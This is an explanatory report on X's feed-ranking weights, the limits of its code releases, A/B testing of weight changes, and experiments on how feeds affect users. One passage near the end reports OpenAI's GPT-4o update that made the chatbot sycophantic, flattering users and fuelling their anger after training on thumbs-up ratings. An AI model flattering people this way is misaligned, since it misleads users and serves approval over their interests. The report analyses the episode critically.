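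A post's score matters only in comparison with the scores of competing posts. According to JOPR, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request and shows about 35. Doubling a post's score might move it from 400th place to 200th, where the user still won't see it, or from 40th to 5th, where she probably will. It won't move a post that is already first.

The other reason is that people who see the post may reply to it or share it, and their reactions change the model's predictions for other people. This feedback can make a small head start grow or die out. In Narayanan's simulation of a spreading post, reach also did not change in proportion to visibility.

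X also adjusts the weighted sum before it has a final order. JOPR describes five steps in the August code:

- X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts rank below all the others but stay in order among themselves.
- X can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place.
- X multiplies the scores of an author's second, third and fourth posts in the same feed by 0.625, 0.4375 and about 0.34, with a minimum of 0.25.
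- X multiplies posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow by 0.75, along with replies and reposts from accounts that she does follow.
- X rearranges the top posts for variety, giving up some of the total score to avoid showing similar posts together.

These steps can matter more than a change of weights. If a post is the third in the feed by an author the user doesn't follow, its score is multiplied by 0.4375 for the repeated author and by 0.75 for being out of network, which leaves 33% of the weighted sum. X then places advertisements and can reorder ordinary posts again so that each ad appears beside suitable content. Both multipliers had the same values in the 2023 code, so some parts of the system have been much more stable than the weights.

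### What the code leaves out

*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, points out that the August release contains the weights in the ranking formula but not the trained parameters of Phoenix, the model that makes the predictions. Readers can see that a reply has ten times the weight of a like, but they can't calculate how likely a particular user is to reply to a particular post. This is the most serious gap for forecasting, because the predictions determine which posts benefit from each weight.

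Researchers had complained about the same gap in the January release. Thickstun called that code "redacted" and said it gave a false impression that outsiders could audit the system. Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms, said the release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data can give biased results whatever else its designers do. In August X published the weights, whose absence was another complaint reported by Engadget, but it still withheld the trained model and the user data.

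X has a good reason to withhold user data, which would expose what people read and liked, but there is no easy substitute for it. Narayanan argues that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. According to Leibniz-HBI, bias can also come from the data. If insults and outrage attract many reactions, a model can learn to predict more reactions for such posts, even if X's code contains no explicit preference for them.

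The weights also have no effect on posts that never reach the ranking stage. The repository describes how X gathers candidate posts, but it omits the live retrieval server and the indexes it searches. If X retrieved twice as many posts about politics, the feed could become more political without any change to the weights.

X also kept private its rule-violation classifiers, which use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X told reporters that publishing them would help spammers and other bad actors. In the published code, several of the cut-offs for violation severity are set to 9.99, a placeholder. The concern about evasion is reasonable, but these systems can remove a post from recommendations however high it scores. JOPR found that posts from strangers face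 26 more visibility checks than posts from accounts the user follows, so a post can reach only its author's followers.

The public code also omits some switches. ThePeterMick found labels that can cancel the points a post gets for replies, but the last switch needed to activate them was not published. He guessed that the switch was on, but nobody outside X can check.

Finally, a release cannot show how users and producers will respond to a change. The August release gave people new reasons to change their posts. Foreground Digital, for example, told its readers that making posts people forward is "the whole game". If enough producers take such advice, the posts competing for a place in the feed will change, and a forecast based on last month's posts may be wrong even if it was calculated correctly.

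### What outsiders can check

X let outside researchers examine the August code before publishing it, and they were able to train and run the Phoenix scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Anyone can now do something similar on a small scale, because the release includes training code, synthetic data and reduced configurations. Outsiders can change a weight, run the scorer on invented users and see whether the order of posts changes. They can also propose changes for X's engineers to review. The May release allowed far less, and its code would not compile.

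A successful run confirms that the published code works, but not that X uses it. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that the public can see the same ranking code the platform uses every day. In July Musk had promised to invite third-party reviewers to confirm that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review would be valuable because a company can change weights without changing code. *Engagement Weight Calculator* makes this point about the 2023 weights and says that outsiders don't know whether X still uses them.

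X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where some users can download a record of the visibility labels X applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in that month. These records could settle some disputes about particular accounts, which the code can't do because it only lists the possible labels.

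Even careful readers can disagree about what the code does. Antipov reports that X discards posts more than 48 hours old, while JOPR finds different age limits for different sources of posts and calls a single cut-off too broad a description. Malk counts more than 300,000 lines in the release, and several people who analyzed it relied on AI to read it. Anyone basing a decision on a value should find the line that defines it, then check where the program uses it.

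### What outsiders can predict

The code is most useful for predicting the direction of a change when the posts and predictions stay the same. If the weight on replies rises by 1, a post with a predicted 3% chance of a reply gains 0.03 points and a post with a 1% chance gains 0.01. The first post's score therefore rises by 0.02 points relative to the second, whatever the other weights are.

The same reasoning shows that raising an action's weight can never reduce the predicted amount of that action in a whole feed, as long as the pool of posts and the predictions are fixed and X makes no later adjustments. Suppose X shows the 35 posts with the highest weighted sums and then raises only the weight on replies. The old 35 had the highest possible total under the old weights, so a different 35 can have a higher total under the new weights only if they gain more points from the increase, which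 means they have more predicted replies.

Phoenix makes this kind of analysis easier because it scores each candidate post independently, so adding a post to the pool does not change the predictions for the rest. X can reuse a set of scored posts for up to three minutes, so someone testing a forecast in the app should wait that long before refreshing.

Knowing that a formula gives more weight to replies isn't enough to predict whether the extra replies will be friendly. Someone reading Facebook's formula in 2018 could have predicted that raising the points for comments would favour posts likely to get comments. To predict that political arguments would benefit, they would also have needed to know which posts people commented on and why.

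A change that X made in July 2026 shows how much can be forecast from published code and weights. X began boosting posts between mutual followers (people who follow each other) because users felt that replies were a "battleground" with strangers, its head of product, Nikita Bier, explained in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). The August code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers.

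Suppose a friend's post has a 1% chance of a reply and a stranger's provocative post has a 3% chance. Without the boost, a reply weight of 5 adds 0.05 to the friend's score and 0.11 to the stranger's, after the stranger's 0.15 is multiplied by 0.75. With the boost, replies add 0.20 to the friend's score. The code therefore supports a prediction that friends' posts will rise, especially those likely to get replies. The effect will be small for users whose friends rarely post. The boost also raises posts from friends who start arguments.

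In August Bier, who had by then left the job, said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of rage bait, posts that provoke angry replies. He claimed that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The published weights don't match the 15x figure, if he was describing the same change, because going from 5 to 20 multiplies the weight by four. The weights can't be used to check the claimed drop in rage bait, which depends on what users saw before and after the change, and the statement that 404 Media quotes doesn't explain how X measured it.

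## Testing a weight change before launch

A platform's engineers can test a new weight on some of their users to see how people react, while outsiders who read X's code have to guess. The engineers usually pick a set of candidate weights, estimate the effect of each from past data, run an A/B test of the most promising ones, read the results and decide whether to launch. Each of these steps can let a harmful change through.

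### Choosing candidates and replaying past sessions

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how weight changes are tested at Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to boards. Going from an idea to a launch often takes weeks or months. The team varied only the two weights that contributed most to a Pin's score, one for saves and one for views of related Pins. They tested 49 combinations, using seven values for each weight within ranges they considered safe. A short list keeps the experiment manageable, but it rules out any better combination that isn't on it.

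Engineers then estimate the effects of each candidate set of weights. At Facebook, they replayed past sessions through the ranking system with the new weights and added up the predictions for the posts it would have shown. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) compared these forecasts with A/B tests of the same weights. The forecasts correlated with the test results but tended to exaggerate the effects, and the errors grew as the weights moved further from the current ones. The likely cause is that people have limited time and attention, so a feed with twice as many posts worth discussing won't get twice as many comments. The errors also depended on which weights the engineers changed, so no standard correction would work.

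A worse problem is that replay can miss harm. Raising the weight on comments can't reduce the number of predicted comments in a feed, for the reason given earlier for X, so the replay would look like a success even if every extra comment were an insult. Replay also can't show a harm that nobody has built a model to predict.

Pinterest used real reactions instead of predictions. For 1.25% of requests, it chose one of the 49 combinations at random and recorded what the user did. To judge a new policy, the engineers averaged the results of the requests where the random choice matched the policy's choice. This method is simple and fair, but it uses only about one in 49 recorded requests and measures only the immediate response.

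The forecasts were still sometimes wrong about the direction of a change. The new policies chose weights separately for each request, and one setting controlled how much they favored related views over saves. The table compares the forecasts with two-week A/B tests.

| Setting | Saves, forecast | Saves, A/B test | Related views, forecast | Related views, A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
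| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related views, and conclude that the forecasts are a reliable guide. Correlations from only three settings are weak evidence. Forecasts can also correlate highly with results and still have the wrong sign. In a second experiment, the forecast for the people who saved Pins most often was a 0.75% rise in related views, but all three A/B tests found a fall of between 0.20% and 0.33%.

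Errors like these matter most for guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a set amount. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that searches a grid of weights, keeps the ones that pass every guardrail according to an offline estimate, and can repeat the search daily. A daily schedule leaves no time to test each new set for two weeks, so if an estimate is wrong, users could be shown a feed ranked with weights that fail a guardrail.

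In one case, Letham and Bakshy tuned 13 settings by combining 160 replays with only 40 live tests, using a statistical model to estimate the replays' errors. In most of the first 20 live tests, the settings broke at least one limit, and in the rest they did no better than the weights staff had set by hand. Live tests change real people's feeds, so screening candidates well beforehand also protects the users in the test.

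### The A/B test

An A/B test assigns the new weights to users at random, so it can separate the effect of the weights from everything else that happens in the same two weeks. Pinterest gave each version 1% of its home feed traffic. The team tracked saves, related views and "successful sessions", meaning sessions with at least one key positive action.

They also tested an ordinary reweighting and published the numbers, which companies rarely do. For everyone in the test group, they raised the weight on related views, one of the two most influential weights, by 30%, from 9.1 to 11.83, and set the weight on saves to a new fixed value. Related views rose by only 0.07%, saves fell by 0.24% and successful sessions rose by 0.02%. Effects this small are hard to measure even for common actions.

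### Why tests miss rare harms

To decide how many users a test needs, engineers often use a rule of thumb:

users per group = 16 × variance ÷ (difference to detect)²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls the rule widely adopted, and Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* describes a similar formula. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

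For a harm that either happens to a user or doesn't, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of users affected. If a harm affects 0.1% of users during the test, the variance is about 0.001. A 1% relative rise would take the share from 0.1% to 0.101%, a difference of 0.00001. The rule gives 16 × 0.001 ÷ 0.00001², or about 160 million users per group. A 10% rise is ten times as large, so detecting it takes a hundredth as many users, or about 1.6 million per group.

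| Share of users harmed | Users per group to detect a 1% rise | Users per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million | 14,000 |
| 1% | 16 million | 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 160 million | 1.6 million |
| 0.01% | 1.6 billion | 16 million |

With 1.6 million users in each group, about 1,600 people on the old weights come to harm. If the new weights raise that number by 1%, 16 more people come to harm in the other group. But the difference between two groups of this size typically varies by about 57 people through chance alone, so an increase of 16 is too small to detect reliably. The test would show a significant change about 6% of the time, barely more often than if the new weights had no effect.

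Few platforms could run the larger test. *GoalRank* (2025) describes a platform with over half a billion daily users that split its traffic into eight groups. Comparing two of those groups, with about 63 million users each, would be enough to detect a rise of about 1.6% in our example harm, which affects 0.1% of users. *SWIM* (2026) reports a test on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. If each group in that test had 20 million people, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 2.8%, or over 11,000 more people harmed across the whole app.

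The same Kuaishou test measured a change in retention very precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 0.09%. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) explains why precision can differ so much between measures. The number of users needed to detect a given relative change grows with the square of a measure's relative variability, which is its standard deviation divided by its average. If 60% of users come back, detecting a 1% relative change takes about 107,000 users per group. Detecting the same relative change in the rare harm takes 1,500 times as many, so a test with ample users for the main metric can be far too small for a guardrail metric.

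A finding of "no significant change" in a guardrail metric is weak evidence of safety if the test was too small. Even if the two groups of 1.6 million had the same number of people harmed, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7% to +7%. A safer rule is to launch only if the top of the interval is below the largest rise in harm the platform would accept. If no practical test can meet that rule, a team that launches anyway at least knows that it hasn't ruled out an unacceptable rise.

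Running the test for longer helps somewhat. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) points out that precision depends on both the number of users and the length of the test. If a longer test doubles the share of users who are harmed, it needs about half as many users to detect the same relative rise. Tracking a more common warning sign can reduce the number of users needed far more. If the sign affects 5% of users, the test needs about 3 million users per group to detect a 1% relative rise, but the sign is useful only if it rises when the harm does.

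### What a good result can hide

Companies often judge a test by the same actions that the new weights reward. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) counts time in the app, likes, follows and comments as "user satisfaction metrics". By that standard, a weight that provokes angry comments would count as increasing satisfaction. According to published accounts, Facebook's tests of MSI before launch had a similar weakness.

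A team that looks only at short-term engagement can also reject a change that people would come to prefer. Wu and colleagues say that aggressive attempts to make Google Discover's feed more varied often reduce engagement in the short term.

An average can hide harm to a minority, so teams also need results for separate groups. For example, one of Pinterest's policies raised saves by 0.36% overall and by 3.36% among moderately active users, but lowered them by 1.42% among the least active users.

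Splitting the results by group has limits. In a group that makes up 5% of users, the smallest change the test can detect is about 4.5 times as large as in the full sample. A team that checks 20 groups should expect one false alarm on average, even if nothing has changed. Results can also move a good deal by chance in large groups. Pinterest's most frequent savers got the same setting in all three versions of the test, yet their saves changed by −0.09%, +0.36% and −0.11%. Teams should choose the groups that matter before they see the results. They may be unable to identify some of those groups, such as users who have an eating disorder or are easily drawn into arguments.

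### Effects that spread between groups

An A/B test assumes that the new weights affect only the people who get them, but people on a social network affect each other. Suppose half the users get weights that lead them to write 20% more hostile comments, and they aim their comments equally at both groups. Everyone now receives 10% more hostile comments. The test would detect the increase if it compared how many hostile comments each group writes, but not if it compared only how many each group receives, because that number rises equally in both groups.

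The ranking system can also spread effects between the two groups, because it trains on behavior from both. What it learns from people with the new weights can change the feeds of people with the old ones, and videos that become popular in one group may also rank higher in the other. These effects usually make the groups more alike, so the test underestimates the effect of the new weights. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the same weights to whole clusters of friends or whole countries, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

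### Short tests and holdouts

Pinterest tested for two weeks and Kuaishou for one. *SWIM* treats a seven-day retention measure as a key indicator of long-term use, but a week is too short to show whether people will be glad they used the app. It is also too short for most producers to work out what the new weights reward and change what they post.

Early and late results can differ, as they did when MSI stopped increasing use of Facebook about a year after its launch. A holdout gives slow effects time to appear. The platform keeps a randomly chosen group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old weights for several months after launching the new ones. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each group, even those who stopped using the app. Otherwise, if the new weights drive unhappy people away, the average could improve just because those people left.

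Holdouts have limits too. On an app with 400 million users, a 1% holdout has 4 million people. If a harm affects 0.1% of people, engineers who compare the holdout with all the other users can reliably detect only a rise of about 4.5% or more. If the platform holds back every launch from the same people, it learns the combined effect of the launches but not which one caused harm. People in the holdout also see posts by producers who have adapted to the new weights, so the comparison misses much of the harm caused by that adaptation. And if engineers retrain the prediction models during the holdout, the old weights may no longer suit the models, which would make the new weights look better than they are.

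### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a temporary boost to the scores of a few videos and followed its effects for eight weeks after it ended. The boost did not change the ranking weights, but the findings are relevant to testing because they suggest that a brief change to a ranking can have effects that outlast it.

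One of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. each night from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed number of points to these clips' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 who had no boost.

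During the campaign, people with the boost used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group did, and 2.18% more overall. Their viewing of live streams, which a different system recommends, did not change. The platform had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day.

Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by about 93% among people who received one because of the boost. That figure is probably too high, because its base is close to the average late-night use of all users. Anyone who got a boosted clip was, by definition, on the app in the middle of the night, so these people probably already used it more than average late at night.

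The next table uses one weekly figure per user, which is why its first row differs slightly from the daily results above.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear change |

Measurements that ended after the campaign week would have shown the direction of the effect, but not how long it would last or how much it would shrink. The evidence that the effect persisted is strong for late-night use but much weaker for total use, because several of the weekly results for total use are only marginally significant.

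The researchers think the recommender learned from the campaign. They believe it had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Because those people rarely saw such videos, the system had little data to correct its estimate of their tastes. The boosted clip produced new reactions, which the system used to choose later videos.

Changes in people's feeds fit this account. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain a larger share of recommendations, and the changes lasted after the boost ended. Games gained almost 4% in relative terms, while books lost about 2.4%. Celebrity entertainment gained only 1.5% during the boost and 0.6% afterwards, which is surprisingly little if the system had mainly detected users' interest in celebrities.

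Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. If the clips had been persuasive or merely novel, the effect should have faded quickly and been limited to closely related content. If they had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become especially likely to watch the celebrity-related videos they were offered. Instead, people became slightly more likely to watch recommended videos in most categories, with no clear link to celebrities. The clips may also have strengthened people's attachment to the whole app, but that should probably have increased live-stream viewing too.

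Habit is harder to rule out. The researchers argue that people acting out of habit would have kept watching the same mix of videos. But someone who stayed up late during the campaign might have kept doing so out of habit, and the feed may offer more games at 3 a.m. than in the afternoon. That would fit both the changed mix and the late-night use, which stayed high after the effect on total use had faded.

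The learning explanation also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The researchers inferred from the feeds that the model had learned, and did not observe it updating.

Random assignment makes it fairly convincing that the boost increased late-night use, but the explanation is less certain. The study covers one campaign on one platform, the company kept the size of the boost secret, and nobody measured sleep or well-being. The results don't show how large the lasting effects of a new weight would be. But a new weight changes what people see and therefore what the models learn, so engineers should keep measuring after a test ends. They should also randomly reassign people for the next test, in case the last one is still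 affecting their feeds.

This campaign would have looked like a success on an engagement metric, because total use went up. The platform could see that it had backfired only because it had measured late-night use, which the campaign was meant to reduce.

### Deciding whether to launch

A team can usually find a favorable reading of test results after seeing them. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a test in which watch time fell slightly and long-term daily users rose by 0.01%, within a stated range of −0.012% to +0.012%. The paper calls this nearly significant and suggests that people watched less because they were exploring more videos. That explanation may be true, but the result is equally compatible with no benefit. Teams can guard against favorable readings by writing down, before the test, which results would stop the launch.

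Good test results can also be misleading, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts and fueled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was training a model rather than ranking a feed, but the problem was similar because training also combined several signals. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

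OpenAI said that the use of ratings and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. The company launched the update because the user signals were positive, and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking launches over problems that its testers notice, even when the A/B tests look good.

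## Measuring whether users were harmed

Platforms' own tests mostly record what people do. Researchers also need to know how people feel, what they think of one another, and whether they wanted to see the posts they got to tell whether a ranking harms them. Several teams have collected this evidence from real users, but they tested very different changes. Some teams changed the weights in a formula, while others moved or removed one kind of post and left the rest in order. The best-known experiments replaced the whole ranking with a chronological feed.

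New weights affect people by changing where posts appear in their feeds, so only experiments that change weights or move one kind of post give direct evidence about the effects of reweighting. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one cannot show what a new weight would do, because the two differ in too many other ways.

### Anger and satisfaction on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's whole ranking with a chronological feed in February 2023, without the company's help. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the top ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every post, with the two sets mixed in random order.

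The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological posts in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary among chronological posts.

| Survey question | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Does the author sound angry? | +0.47 |
| Does the political post express hostility to the other side? | +0.24 |
| Does the post make the reader angry? | +0.27 |
| Does the post make the reader happy? | +0.12 |
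| Does the political post improve the reader's view of political opponents? | −0.17 |
| Does the reader want to see posts like this? | +0.06 |
| Does the reader want to see political posts like this? | −0.18 |

In Twitter's ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The share expressing hostility to the other side was 46%, compared with 38%.

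In the satisfaction results, users only slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, and they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones. The actions Twitter was predicting therefore seem to have been a particularly poor guide to what users would prefer on reflection when the posts were political.

Twitter published its weights about a month later, and they strongly favored replies over likes. The audit can't confirm that these weights caused its results, because the ranked feed also differed from the chronological one in its predictions and its supply of posts. The sample leaned heavily towards the Democrats (78%), and the survey recorded people's reactions to single posts, not how they felt after weeks of using the feed.

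### Giving people what they say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' own answers by taking the roughly 20 posts each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. These posts expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ones Twitter had chosen, and they left readers happier.

But the simulated feed also narrowed the range of views. Nearly all the fall in partisan posts came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, while the share of posts hostile to the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's ranking had shown readers more posts from their opponents than the chronological feed did (16% of political posts, compared with 11%).

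The researchers improved the simulated feed by changing how it broke ties. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many posts tied, and the first simulation ordered tied posts at random. When the researchers put posts without hostility first in each tie, the feed satisfied users just as well, contained much less divisive content and no longer reinforced echo chambers. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the simulated feed. The simulation also had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find more posts from the other side that are civil and that people would welcome.

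### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a much longer experiment. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

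Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the ranked feed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
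| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the ranking on had statistically significant effects, including on how much priority people gave to inflation, immigration and crime, but switching it off did not. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported, their well-being, or their affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other one.

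The shifts of 4.7 and 5.5 points are imprecise because they come from only the 1,206 people, out of 4,965, who had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.5-point shift runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

To explain the pattern, the researchers examined what people saw and whom they followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off does not undo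 its effect, because people keep following the same accounts.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether the two effects differ, which is needed because one result being significant and the other insignificant doesn't prove that they do. On an index combining all the political attitudes, switching on moved people 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching off moved them 0.017 in the same direction. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, these numbers would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.141, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the asymmetry is probably real.

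The explanation for the asymmetry is less certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for such characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality differences could still explain part of the pattern.

The experiment also can't show whether X's formula favored conservative views because they were conservative. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same weights could move users in the opposite political direction in another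 country or year.

### The 2020 experiments at Facebook and Instagram

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they hypothesized, among other things, that this would reduce polarization over political issues.

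In a study published in *Science* in 2023, people on a chronological feed used Facebook and Instagram less and saw a very different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) dispute this last finding. They point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed they used for comparison. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November.

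To estimate how much a fall of that size matters, we can undo it. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. Dividing 59 by 0.76 to reverse the fall gives about 78, so the gap shrinks from 41% to 22%. But the first 40 days of the experiment came before the election, and if the fall affected only the remaining 51 days, the gap would be about 32%. On either assumption, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown people a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, though by a narrower margin. The calculation is only approximate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

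Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing the existing ranking with a different alternative might have changed their results. That doesn't address the critics' complaint, which is about the feed used for comparison. The critics say only that a "considerable portion" of the reported difference may be due to the emergency changes, and they note that those changes and the experiment didn't cover exactly the same period.

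The dispute is mainly about what people saw, and it doesn't overturn the null results on attitudes. But it narrows their meaning, because for part of the study Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. An ordinary version might have affected people differently. The public still doesn't know the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes, and Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reasonably argues that this information should be public.

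Two other experiments from the same collaboration are closer to reweighting because they targeted particular kinds of post. One removed reshared content from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The researchers concluded that reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions. The other demoted posts from sources that shared the user's politics and had no detectable effect on polarization. Facebook had earlier decided to reward posts that people reshared. The first experiment suggests that a large change in the weight on reshares could substantially change how much political news people see without measurably changing their opinions within three months.

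### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the more specific idea that hostile political posts polarize people wherever they come from. *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a person's X feed and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes. These included animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

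The experiment involved 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. After three days with no changes, the extension altered the feeds of two treatment groups for a week. It pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. It added about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds for the other group, which raised the number they saw by 23%. Each treatment group had its own control group.

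People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first), so neither result would be very convincing on its own. They are much more persuasive together, because feelings changed in opposite directions when the researchers reduced and increased the same kind of post.

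Surveys inside the feed also showed effects on mood. With fewer hostile posts, anger fell by 5.1 points out of 100 and sadness by 3.7. With more of them, anger rose by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4. Calm and excitement did not change. The survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on any emotion, so the effect on mood was probably brief.

Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

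In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If people like, repost and reply to both kinds of political post at the same rates, no set of weights on those actions can separate them. Lower weights on engagement would push down moderate political posts along with the hostile ones. To lower only the hostile ones, a platform would need a signal that differs between the two, such as a classifier's score or survey responses.

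Moving posts can also change what the platform recommends next. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak used automated YouTube accounts and moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list. YouTube then recommended fewer harmful videos.

### Changing the weights and asking people about the results

Few studies change the weights and also ask users how they are doing. Neither Pinterest's reweighting test nor the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues measured how users felt. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment that varied how much a ranking rewarded engagement and how much it was personalized. Together, the two made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content. Because this is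 a joint effect, it is weaker evidence about rewarding engagement alone.

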